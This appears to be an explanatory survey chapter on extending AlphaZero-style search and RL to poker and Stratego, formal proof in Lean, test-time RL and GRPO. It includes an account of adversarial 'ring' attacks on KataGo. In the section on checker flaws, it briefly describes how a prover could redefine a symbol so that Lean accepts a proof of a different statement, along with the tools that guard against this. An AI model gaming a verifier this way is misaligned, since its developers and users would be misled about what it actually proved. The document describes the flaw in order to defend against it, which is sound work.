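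ReBeL's value network evaluates positions of this kind, and its search looks for an equilibrium instead of a single best move. The results of the search become training data, and in a game without hidden information the method reduces to something close to AlphaZero. ReBeL beat a top professional at two-player hold'em. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains why the probabilities are necessary: the public actions alone don't determine a value for the network to learn. AlphaZero's method transferred to poker only after researchers changed what counts as a position and replaced the tree search.

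### Larger games with hidden information

A hold'em player can have 1,326 different hands. In Stratego, a board wargame in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces, there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, too many to list with a probability for each.

In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2025) address a similar problem in Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board. A player may have to consider a million possible positions, and reasoning fully about what each player knows about the other's knowledge can involve 10¹⁸ positions. Their program, Obscuro, samples a few hundred of the possible positions, ignores those that matter only through long chains of reasoning about what each player thinks the other thinks, and searches for an approximate equilibrium among the rest. This method loses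 the theoretical guarantees, but Obscuro scored 85.1% over 1,000 games against the previous best program and plays at a superhuman level.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego program that beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. It cost less than $8,000 to train. Its self-play games use no search. During a match, a second network guesses the hidden pieces, and the program plays out each candidate move under many such guesses. It then makes one more RL update that applies only to the current decision.

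In Stratego, this search raised the network's Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218 while using about 300 times as much computation per move. The 123-point gain is small compared with the 2,130-point gain in Go, although Sokota and colleagues warn that the randomness of good Stratego play compresses Elo differences. The update includes a penalty for departing from the network's original policy. Without this penalty, the rating fell to 1,733, far below the 2,095 the network achieved without search. The simulations use the network to play both sides, so an unrestrained search learns to exploit that network's peculiarities, which other opponents don't share.

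Kubicek and colleagues replaced the single update with longer training on the current situation. Their program won more than 80% of its Battleship games against an opponent without this training. In games small enough for exploitability to be calculated exactly, the extra training greatly improved weak strategies, but the safeguarded version made the strongest ones slightly worse in two of the three games tested. The researchers attributed this decline to noise and too little computation time.

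Learning can also produce strong play with little help from search. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network to play a real-time strategy game with hidden information. Their method made winning actions more likely and did not use tree search to supply the training targets. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the network beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

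### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that follows AlphaZero's approach and plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained to beat it. In the most successful attack, the adversary leads KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger in time. One of the researchers learned the attack and, without a computer's help, won convincingly against several superhuman Go programs.

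More search did not remove the weakness. The attack could still beat KataGo when KataGo used 10 million simulations per move, 12,500 times as many as AlphaZero used in training. This is probably because the search uses the same value network to evaluate every position. Averaging cancels out unrelated errors, but here almost every continuation contains the same misjudged ring, so the errors are in the same direction and do not cancel. Self-play would correct these errors only if such rings came up often enough in its games.

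KataGo's high rating was still accurate for ordinary opponents. Elo summarises results against a particular group of players, and Jones notes that it assumes strength is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should usually beat C. An attacker looks for exceptions to this pattern, so anyone who expects deliberate attacks needs to know the program's exploitability. Nobody can calculate that for full-size Go. Researchers can only keep attacking the program, and a failed attack doesn't prove that it is safe.

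KataGo's developer then added positions from the attacks to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defense by training the adversary further. A new ring attack won 65% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo, which used 4,096 simulations per move. The developer added positions from that attack too, but another adversary, which builds a larger and more oblong ring, won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 simulations per move. Both win rates are lower than the original attack achieved against an undefended KataGo, so the extra training probably made attacks harder to find, but it did not remove the weakness.

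## Formal proof treated as a game

Formal proof is a natural place to test whether AlphaZero's method also works with a new reward, because a proof that Lean has checked stays correct no matter who examines it. A Go program, by contrast, can beat every known opponent and still lose to a new attack.

### A small proof, move by move

A proof in Lean starts from a *goal*, which is the statement to prove together with the assumptions the proof may use. A person or a program then enters a command known as a *tactic*. The tactic either finishes the goal or replaces it with new goals, and proving all the new goals proves the old one. Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, illustrate this with a proof that adding the same number to both sides of an inequality preserves it. With different letters, and in the older version of Lean they used, it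 reads:

```
example (a b c : ℕ) (h : a ≤ b) : a + c ≤ b + c :=
begin
  induction c,
  { exact h },
  { rw nat.succ_le_succ_iff,
    exact c_ih }
end
```

The first line assumes that a ≤ b, names this assumption h, and sets the goal a + c ≤ b + c. The table shows the goals after that, where k is the number that the induction introduces.

| Tactic | Effect | Goals still open |
|---|---|---|
| `induction c` | Splits the goal into the case c = 0 and the step from k to k + 1 | a + 0 ≤ b + 0 and a + (k + 1) ≤ b + (k + 1) |
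| `exact h` | Finishes the first goal, which is the assumption h | a + (k + 1) ≤ b + (k + 1) |
| `rw nat.succ_le_succ_iff` | Uses a library theorem to remove the 1 from both sides | a + k ≤ b + k |
| `exact c_ih` | Finishes the goal, because the induction step may assume the case k | None |

When formal proof is treated as a game, the open goals are the position and a tactic is a move. A tactic that does not apply is an illegal move, and Lean rejects it. The prover wins when no goals remain and Lean's *kernel*, the small core program that checks finished proofs, accepts the result.

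Formal proof meets several conditions that AlphaZero's loop depends on. Lean computes the effect of every move exactly, and a program can return to an earlier position as often as it needs to. An accepted proof is a clear win, but a failed search is ambiguous, because the statement may be false or the prover may have stopped too soon.

### How proof differs from Go

AlphaZero chooses from a fixed list of moves, but provers can't list every possible tactic, because a tactic is text that can contain any formula or theorem name. Provers therefore sample a few tactics from a language model at each goal. Lample and colleagues point out that if all of these fail, the search has no information about which others to try.

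A Go player can often recover from a poor move, but a poor tactic can leave a prover with a goal that can't be proved. To show that x ≤ y, for example, a prover may choose some number z and try to show that x ≤ z and z ≤ y. If it picks a z smaller than x, then x ≤ z is false, and further search can't prove it.

Another difference is that a Go search can concentrate on the opponent's most likely replies, while a prover has to deal with every goal that a tactic creates, including one that looks easy but turns out to be false. Proving can be described as a game against an opponent who always picks the hardest remaining goal, but unlike a self-play opponent, this one does not learn or set problems of a suitable difficulty.

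A prover therefore needs problems from elsewhere, and it also needs to start from something better than random weights. Lample and colleagues say a randomly initialised model would never produce a valid tactic, so they first trained theirs on human proofs, including 144,000 proof steps from Mathlib, Lean's community library. Mathlib has since grown to more than 267,000 theorems, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*.

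### Searching when a goal splits in two

HyperTree Proof Search, developed mainly at Meta, adapts AlphaZero's search to these conditions. It stores a visit count and a total value for each tactic at each goal, and repeats three steps:

1. Select. Starting from the theorem, the program picks a tactic much as AlphaZero picks a move. If the tactic creates several goals, the program continues into all of them. The result is a partial proof with several loose ends, where AlphaZero would have a single path.
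2. Expand. At each loose end, the policy proposes tactics and Lean runs them. The program keeps the valid ones and adds the goals they create to the tree.
3. Back up. A proved goal is worth 1, and a goal at which every tactic has failed is worth 0. For any other new goal, the value function estimates the chance of finding a proof. The program multiplies the values of goals that a proof needs together, and adds the result to the running total for each tactic it selected.

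In an example from the paper by Lample and colleagues, the search has tried two tactics once each at goal G. Tactic A has an average value of 0.30. Tactic B, which splits G into two goals, G₁ and G₂, has an average value of 0.50. The search selects B and continues into both goals. The tactic chosen at G₁ creates two goals, X and Y, and the tactic chosen at G₂ creates one, Z. Proving X, Y and Z would prove G.

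When the program expands these three, one of the sampled tactics proves X, so X is worth 1. The value function gives 0.1 to Y and 0.4 to Z. G₁ is then worth 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, G₂ is worth 0.4, and the whole attempt is worth 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. B's total rises to 0.54 over two visits, so its average falls to 0.27, below A's 0.30. The next simulation will try A unless the policy strongly favours B.

Averaging the two halves would have given 0.25 and hidden the problem with Y. Multiplying them assumes that success on one goal is independent of success on the other, an assumption Lample and colleagues make for simplicity. If both goals depended on the same missing lemma (an intermediate result) and the prover had a 30% chance of finding it, the chance of proving both could be 30%, but the product would be 9%.

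After a successful search, the policy learns from the tactics in the proof. The value function learns from goals the search proved, goals where every tactic it tried failed, and its own updated estimates for heavily visited goals that were neither. Lample and colleagues tested this training in Lean, in the proof system Metamath, and in Equations, a simplified system they built for mathematical identities. On Metamath theorems kept out of training, it raised the share proved within 32 attempts from 61.2% to 72.4%. On miniF2F, a set of school competition problems in Lean, the share proved within 64 attempts rose from 35.3% to 41.0%. Meta AI announced that the prover had solved ten problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school students.

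Training the policy on the search's visit statistics, as AlphaZero does, worked less well here than training it only on the shortest proofs the search had found. The first method solved 37.5% of the Equations problems and the second solved 78.1%. The gap was much smaller on the withheld Metamath theorems, at 54.4% against 58.8%. This is likely because every step in a finished proof is known to work, whereas visit counts elsewhere in the tree reflect the value function's estimates. The value function still helped guide the search, since removing it lowered the Equations score to 65.6%.

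Lample and colleagues expected that the existing libraries would eventually provide too little training data. They suggested automatically generating new theorems for provers to train on, much as game programs train on games they generate through self-play.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof obtained its problems mainly by *autoformalisation*, the automatic translation of mathematics from ordinary language into a formal one. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how a fine-tuned version of the Gemini language model translated about one million problems. Nature Asia's *A mathematics medal-worthy AI system* (2025) reports that this produced 80 million formal statements, or about 80 for each original problem.

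The prover combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. Given a statement, it searches over proof steps in Lean for a proof or disproof. Lean checks the result, and training on each verified result improves the model's ability to solve harder problems. This training ran for weeks before the 2024 IMO and covered millions of problems.

Trying to disprove statements is useful for machine-translated problems. If the translator drops a condition and makes a true theorem false, a proof search can only fail, but a disproof gives the model a definite result to learn from. A mistranslated problem can therefore still be a good exercise, as long as the system gets credit only for what it has proved. The range of difficulty in the collection partly replaces an opponent, because problems that were out of reach become solvable as the model improves.

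At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they earned full marks on four of the six problems, for a score of 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

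The contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others, after people had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Hubert and colleagues also report that AlphaProof trained on variants of the hardest problems before answering them, so the result does not show what search alone could do.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents a collection of research-level statements in Lean, later tested a slightly updated AlphaProof without that extra training. The model, which has 3 billion parameters (adjustable weights), proved 43.1% of 100 statements using 1,000 simulations each and 48.7% using 16,000, so sixteen times as much search added 5.6 percentage points.

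AlphaProof is good evidence that the method transfers, because the loop of search, exact checking and learning worked in a domain with no opponent and no fixed list of moves. But unlike AlphaZero, which started from nothing, AlphaProof needed a model that already produced plausible mathematics and a million problems written by people.

### Provers that reason in text first

Several provers from 2025 rely less on tree search and more on reasoning in ordinary language. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, trained a model that reasons in text and then writes the entire Lean proof. It uses no tree search when answering, unlike its predecessor, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5.

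To create the first training examples, a general language model outlined each proof as a series of smaller claims. It marked each gap with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and a smaller model filled in the gaps. Ren and colleagues then joined the pieces into complete proofs and attached the general model's reasoning. In each round of the RL stage that followed, the model being trained wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems. A proof received a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 otherwise. The update favoured proofs that scored better than the others for the same problem, so it needed no value function.

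The largest version solved 61.9% of the miniF2F test problems in one attempt, 82.4% within 32 attempts and 88.9% within 8,192. Writing out the reasoning first greatly improved results on PutnamBench, a set of problems from the Putnam, a North American undergraduate competition. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the model solved 49 of 658 when it reasoned first and 16 when it wrote the proof directly.

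Ren and colleagues also list results for provers that use tree search. The best of these, with 7 billion parameters, solved 70.8% of miniF2F, while their own model of that size solved 75.6% within 32 attempts. The comparison does not isolate the effect of search, because their model had learned from the output of a model almost a hundred times larger.

ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 (Chen, Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025) proves one lemma at a time, a step larger than a single tactic but smaller than a whole proof, and keeps each lemma that Lean accepts. It can also search Mathlib and run short programs. The reward is +1 for a complete proof and −1 for anything else. During RL, the model's success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while its average number of tool calls fell from about 15 to 10.

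For harder problems, one model writes a proof in ordinary language and another turns it into an outline of lemmas. The prover then tries to prove or disprove each lemma. If it disproves one, the system revises the outline. If it can do neither, the system splits the lemma into smaller ones. This produces a tree of lemmas, and the system does not run a Monte Carlo search over tactics. Lean can check that the lemmas together imply the theorem, but it cannot check whether an unproved lemma is true or any easier than the original problem. The outlining model therefore trains partly on the judgement of other language models, although the final proof must still pass Lean.

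Seed-Prover 1.5's prover alone, with up to 64 runs per problem, solved 359 of 660 PutnamBench problems, and the full system solved 580, or 87.9%. The full system used about 10 days on one Nvidia H20 chip for each problem. According to the same paper, AlphaProof solved 56.1% with about 500 days on one of Google's TPU chips. The chips differ, so the ratio of these times is only a rough guide to efficiency, and Seed-Prover 1.5 could also draw on better language models.

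Harmonic's Aristotle kept the tree search (Harmonic team, 2025, *Aristotle*). A model with more than 200 billion parameters proposes steps and estimates values, and the program merges positions that differ only superficially. When a step creates several goals, the search works on the hardest first, so a step that leads nowhere fails early. HyperTree Proof Search works on all the goals at once. Aristotle can also try to prove the negation of any single goal. Because many different texts can express the same step, the probability of any one wording is a poor guide to the probability of the step, so Aristotle samples repeatedly and counts how often each step comes up.

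This search is part of a larger loop like Seed-Prover's. Aristotle drafts a proof in ordinary language, breaks it into lemmas and translates them into Lean. After a failed attempt, it keeps the lemmas it has proved and revises the rest.

At the 2025 IMO, Aristotle and the original Seed-Prover each solved five of the six problems with machine-checked proofs, which is gold-medal standard. Seed-Prover wrote whole proofs and revised them using the errors Lean reported, so tree search over tactics was not necessary for results at this level. The Harmonic team note that step-by-step and whole-proof systems had been overtaking each other on benchmarks for two years by then.

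These benchmarks are now nearly exhausted. *Formal Conjectures* reports top miniF2F scores above 99%, and two newer systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam. Formalising whole research papers was still harder for Aristotle in a test reported in *LeanMarathon* (2026), which introduces a competing system of the same name. After 40 hours on one paper, Aristotle had left gaps at the two deepest steps, and after 24 hours on another it had not proved the main theorem. The LeanMarathon system completed both formalisations.

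### When the checker accepts the wrong theorem

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check that the formal statement matches what its author meant. *Formal Conjectures* uses the term *misformalisation* for a formal statement that differs from the intended one. Its collection, which Google DeepMind leads, had 7,559 statements in late 2026, including 1,642 open conjectures. By then, contributors had corrected 291 misformalisations of six types.

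| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic: Lean groups the symbols differently from what the writer intended | 9 | A misplaced bracket put "= ∞" inside a limit instead of after it |
| Semantic: an object in Lean behaves in a way the writer overlooked | 103 | A definition required all of a polynomial's coefficients to be odd, including the zeros above its degree |
| Misrepresentation: the translation changes the claim | 140 | The Lean version omitted a condition in the source, which made the statement false |
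| Implicit convention: the source relies on an unstated condition | 23 | A question meant for sufficiently large N covered every N from 1 upwards |
| Reporting: the claim changes as people repeat it | 15 | One source gave "at most" a certain value, and a later one gave exactly that value |
| Mathematical: the original text is wrong | 1 | A problem of Paul Erdős lacked an upper bound, which made it trivial |

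In the first three types, which make up 87% of the cases, the source was clear and the error arose in translation. Many semantic errors occur because Lean gives every operation a result. *Seed-Prover 1.5* lists several such "junk values". For example, 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers, and 1/0 is usually 0. The claim that (a − b) + b = a for all natural numbers is therefore false in Lean, since (2 − 3) + 3 gives 3 rather than 2.

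An audit of the 100 statements in the AlphaProof test above gives some indication of how common such errors are, which the 291 corrections do not. It found at least 14 statements that did not match their sources. Seven of these were still valid problems of at least equal difficulty. Four were impossible to prove as written, so a prover could not earn credit for them, and three were weaker than the intended claim, so a prover could have received credit for proving too little.

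If the formal statement of an open problem is weaker than the original, a proof of it can be mistaken for a discovery. Seed-Prover 1.5 proved formal versions of a number of Erdős's problems, but its developers found that some of the proofs settled only a trivial or simplified version. They left those out of their list of 15 solved problems and described the 15 as relatively simple.

Provers can also find these errors. AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements in the *Formal Conjectures* collection, and when people inspect its successes, they mostly find misformalisations. Aristotle found four false exercises in a Lean version of a textbook by the mathematician Terence Tao, and gave a counterexample to each. This works best for mistakes that make a statement false or too easy. If a wrong statement is as hard as the intended one, a failed attempt on it looks the same as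 a failed attempt on a correct statement.

The checker can also have flaws. *Formal Conjectures* mentions a bug in Lean's kernel, since fixed, that allowed invalid proofs. A program can also leave the text of a theorem unchanged but redefine a symbol in it, so that the kernel correctly accepts a proof of something else. The collection's maintainers guard against this with separate tools, including SafeVerify and Comparator, and they prohibit extra axioms, such as the one behind `sorry`. If a proof passes, a person still has to read the main statement and the definitions it uses, though not the proof.

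It helps if someone has written and reviewed the formal statement before a proof exists, because nobody can then adjust it to fit the proof. The collection provided such statements for several results announced in 2026. Formal proofs used statements already in the collection to confirm the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, and the solution of the Hopf problem in geometry. OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow also used the collection's statement, changing only technical details such as notation and imports.

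## Learning on the problem itself before answering

AlphaProof continued training during the 2024 IMO. It generated variations of the contest problems, and Google DeepMind ran the training loop on them until the system found a full solution. This method, called test-time RL, changes the network's weights to solve one problem, whereas search leaves them unchanged.

### What a search forgets

Rute (2024), in the forum thread *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem*, argued that this forgetting is wasteful even within a single problem. If a prover samples a thousand complete proofs independently, the first 999 attempts do nothing to improve the last. A tree search does better, because many attempts share their opening steps. But if similar goals come up in two branches, the prover has to solve each one separately. Storing the goals already proved helps only when the same goal comes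 up again. Updating the network's weights can also help with similar goals, because a tactic that worked in one branch becomes more likely to be tried on goals of that kind elsewhere.

Rute expected the extra training to be worthwhile once a system spends hours or days on one problem. He wrote this a few days after the IMO announcement, before DeepMind had released the details, so it is an argument rather than a finding.

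### AlphaProof's variants

If every attempt at a hard theorem fails, every attempt gets the same reward, so RL on that theorem alone has no basis for favoring one attempt over another. AlphaProof gets around this by generating easier variants of the theorem. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the prover starts from the general model's weights but trains on the target theorem and its variants instead of the 80 million general problems. It runs its usual training loop on them and keeps returning to the target. For the most difficult problems, Hubert and colleagues used millions of variants.

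As an invented illustration, suppose the target is the theorem that n⁵ − n is divisible by 30 for every natural number n. (AlphaProof would not need test-time RL for anything this easy.) Four useful variants might be:

| Variant | What its proof contributes |
|---|---|
| n³ − n is divisible by 6 | Factoring it as (n − 1)n(n + 1), three consecutive numbers |
| n⁵ − n is divisible by 6 | The same factors again, since n⁵ − n = (n³ − n)(n² + 1) |
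| n⁵ − n is divisible by 5 | Checking the five possible remainders of n |
| n⁵ − n is divisible by 30 when n is a multiple of 5 | Combining divisibility by 5 and by 6 |

A prover that has learned these steps can combine them to prove the target, because 5 and 6 have no common factor. Other variants would be useless. The case n = 7 is a single calculation (16,800 = 30 × 560), and its proof contains nothing that works for general n. The claim that n⁵ and n leave the same remainder on division by 30 restates the target, so it is equally hard and gives no reward until the problem is solved. The method therefore needs variants that are easy enough for the prover to solve and whose proofs share steps with the target's proof.

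Rute cites real examples from an interview with Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind: proving a statement only for even numbers, for rational numbers, or for numbers below some limit. Kohli also said that earlier approaches could not have solved the contest problems even with months of computing, but the contest included no search-only run for comparison.

*ProofOptimizer* (2025) compares ordinary RL with test-time RL on a different task, shortening Lean proofs. On one set of proofs, a model trained with ordinary RL cut the length by 63.6% with a single attempt at each proof and by 70.9% with the best of 32 attempts. Test-time RL cut it by 72.5% and 73.4%. On a set of much longer proofs, ordinary RL cut the length by 14.9% and 21.1%, and test-time RL by 23.8% and 24.2%. Training on the problem made single attempts much better, but further attempts then added less than one percentage point, probably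 because the attempts had become so similar.

### Using the majority answer as the label

AlphaProof relies on Lean to determine which attempts to learn from. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether test-time RL can work without a checker. For each question, the model writes 64 solutions, and the most common final answer serves as the label. Solutions that match the label get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, and the model trains on 32 of the 64. The label is chosen again each time the model returns to the question, so the labels can improve as the model does. Training covers a whole test set at once, using the questions but not the answers.

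Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, an American school competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of easier problems. Training on MATH-500 with the true answers worked only slightly better.

Whether the vote helps depends on how the wrong answers are spread. Here are three invented cases with ten attempts each, where the right answer is 12:

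| Answers | Label | Correct rewards | Answer the update encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 five times, five different wrong answers | 12 | 10 of 10 | 12 |
| 9 twice, 12 once, seven other wrong answers | 9 | 7 of 10 | 9 |
| 9 six times, 12 three times, one other wrong answer | 9 | 1 of 10 | 9 |

AIME had many cases like the middle one. At the start, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers differed from the wrong label and correctly received 0. Zuo and colleagues think this is the main reason the method works even on hard questions. The reason is weaker than the 92% makes it seem, because in the middle case the model receives seven correct rewards and still learns to answer 9.

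Some of the AIME gain may come from the model learning to give its majority answer every time, since its final score of 40.2% is close to the 37% that majority voting scored before training. But this can't explain all the gains, because on AMC, another competition set, a smaller model's average score ended more than 20 points above its majority-vote score before training.

Gains were smaller on harder questions. When the smaller model was trained separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, its score rose from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest level but only from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the 7B mathematics model fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, while five other models gained between 1.2 and 4.9 points. GPQA is multiple choice, so wrong answers are more likely to match one another, which may partly explain these results. Some AIME runs failed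 altogether with a different sampling temperature or batch size.

In the last case in the table, the model starts with a 30% chance of being right, and training pushes that towards zero. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the cycle, in which a popular wrong answer is rewarded and so gains a larger share of the vote each round. It proposes checking answers with an outside tool before counting the votes. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) instead accepts a label only when agreement is strong, and also trains the model away from answers that are probably wrong. Requiring stronger agreement or counting more votes does not help if the model is confident in a wrong answer.

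*StarOR* (2026), which turns written planning problems into mathematical programs, combines four substitutes for the missing answer: whether the program runs, whether separately written versions reach the same result, whether their structures agree, and how they perform on invented test cases. The second and third measure agreement, so a misreading shared by most versions would score well on both. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) noted that there was still no formal account of when a model's own labels are reliable.

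### Training for a single record

Many research problems have no known answer to vote on, but a computer can score any proposed solution. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduces TTT-Discover, a system for such problems. It trains gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on a single problem for 50 rounds of 512 attempts, which costs about $500.

Ordinary RL raises the average reward. TTT-Discover needs only one outstanding solution, and the average can be terrible. For a group of attempts from the same starting point, it therefore weights an attempt with reward R by

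e^(βR) / (mean of e^(βR) over the group) − 1

where a larger β puts more emphasis on the best attempts. The system adjusts β as it goes, and a further term keeps the model from straying too far from its original weights. Suppose that one attempt fails, two match the existing record with a reward of 1.0, and one beats it with 1.1. With β = 20, the weights compare as follows:

| Attempt | Reward | Weight when maximising the average | Weight in TTT-Discover |
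|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | 0 | −0.78 | −1.00 |
| Matches the record (two attempts) | 1.0 | +0.23 | −0.57 |
| Beats the record | 1.1 | +0.33 | +2.15 |

Ordinary RL encourages matching the record almost as much as beating it, while TTT-Discover discourages everything but the improvement.

The system also chooses which earlier solution to build on, using a score much like the one AlphaZero uses to select moves. This score rates complete solutions instead of moves and uses the best result so far instead of the average.

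Yuksekgonul and colleagues report every problem they attempted. The table gives most of them, with 25,600 independent attempts by the untrained model for comparison. (The two AtCoder contests ask for programs that solve planning problems well, and the kernel is a piece of GPU code used in protein-structure prediction.)

| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | Untrained model | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
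| Erdős's minimum overlap problem, upper bound (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality, upper bound (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality, lower bound (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul kernel on an H100 chip, microseconds | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
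| AtCoder fishing-net contest, points | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder production contest, points | 847,674,723 | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
| Removing noise from single-cell gene data, score | 0.64 | – | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The method missed the record on the second autocorrelation inequality, only matched the best known circle packings, and did not beat the top human entry for another GPU kernel, MLA-Decode. Its margin in the fishing-net contest was 65 points in 567,000, and it started from another AI system's program. On the gene data, OpenEvolve, which evolves programs without changing the model's weights, reached 0.70 with the same number of attempts, so training added very little.

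A separate set of runs on the TriMul kernel shows most clearly which parts of the system matter. The full system reached a runtime of 1,203 microseconds. Reusing earlier solutions without training reached 2,061, while training without reuse reached 5,274, compared with 5,352 for independent attempts. Reuse combined with ordinary RL reached 1,986. On this problem, training did almost nothing by itself, and even with reuse it needed the unusual objective to make much difference. Each result comes from a single run on one kernel.

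This is good evidence that the method transfers, but it is narrower than the list of fields suggests. The same procedure, with nearly the same settings, set records in mathematics, GPU code, algorithm design and biology once it was given a new problem description, starting point and scoring method. But in every task the answer is a program or something a program can construct, and a computer can score it in minutes. The biology task was to improve a data-cleaning algorithm and involved no experiments on cells. Eric Sun, an MIT biologist who reviewed the biology work, warned that better scores on such metrics may not lead to better biological insight.

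The method also needs a score that measures partial success. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say it cannot yet handle rewards that are rare or simply pass or fail, so it cannot be applied directly to a Lean proof, which Lean either accepts or rejects. AlphaProof's problem variants serve a similar purpose to a graded score, since proving an easier variant is a kind of partial credit.

### Do the weights have to change?

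In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (October 2026) asked whether a model can retain lessons from earlier attempts better through written notes than through training. They kept the search procedures of TTT-Discover and a similar system, ThetaEvolve, but froze the model's weights. The model instead writes notes on coding mistakes to avoid and ideas that have raised the score, and reads the relevant ones before later attempts.

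The notes gave better results than weight training on all five mathematical tasks and used 83–85% less computation. On Erdős's problem, gpt-oss-120b reached 0.380862 with notes, 0.380876 with training and 0.380945 with neither. With a smaller model, training brought no improvement on the first autocorrelation inequality. Liu and colleagues took the weight-training scores from the original papers instead of rerunning the training, and some of the differences are tiny. They also tested only mathematical constructions, so their results don't contradict the large benefit of training on the TriMul kernel. Still, a search can evidently carry lessons from one attempt to the next without changing the weights.

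In *Evolving in Thought Space*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) train a small model only to suggest changes, while a large frozen model writes the code. One reason for the split is that when a single model does both, training can penalize a good idea because the code was bad. On a puzzle about packing irregular pieces, the method scored 83.19 with gpt-oss-120b writing the code, compared with 83.72 for training gpt-oss-120b itself, and cost about 58% less. With a stronger model, GLM-5.2, writing the code, the score rose to 91.89, above the best human result of 89.10. CORAL, a search system that trains nothing, scored 83.80 with GLM-5.2, although it was limited to 12 hours.

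These successors have cut the cost, but they still rely on computed scores. All seven tasks in *CURIO* (2026), another system from October, have a scoring program that always gives the same solution the same score.

A TTT-Discover run costs $500 and makes 25,600 attempts at a problem, so it makes sense only when the solution is valuable enough. A faster GPU kernel can repay the cost many times over because people run it constantly, but nobody would spend $500 on an ordinary chatbot question. The training aims at one solution to one problem, so the next problem needs a new run. In *Agentic-TTT* (2026), the system learns when to train, when to reuse an earlier adaptation, and when to answer with the model it has.

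## Training language models on answers that can be checked

Developers of reasoning models run RL once, on many thousands of problems, and use the trained model for every later question without training it again for each one. During training, a program checks each final answer, so the method is called RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

### Scoring a group of answers

A common algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It repeats four steps:

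1. Sample. The model writes several answers to the same problem, each with its own reasoning.
2. Score. A program gives each answer a reward, typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Compare. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
4. Update. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

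Suppose that 2 of 8 answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Other groups of eight give these values:

| Right answers | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
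| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a rare correct answer, but the model learns nothing from a group with no correct answers. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, 85% of its groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer. The model also learns nothing from problems it always solves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, got better final results when they left out of the calculation any group whose answers were all right or all wrong, and permanently dropped problems that the model solved at least 90% of the time.

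GRPO also limits how far each update can go. Let ρ be an answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. For an answer with advantage A, training maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · KL

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a right answer by more than 20% brings no further gain until the model writes a new batch. KL measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty for that movement.

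An older algorithm, PPO, uses a value network about as large as the language model itself to estimate how well each answer is going. GRPO does without this network by using the group average as its baseline. But it gives every word of an answer the same advantage, so if a correct answer includes unnecessary steps, the update makes those steps more likely too.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

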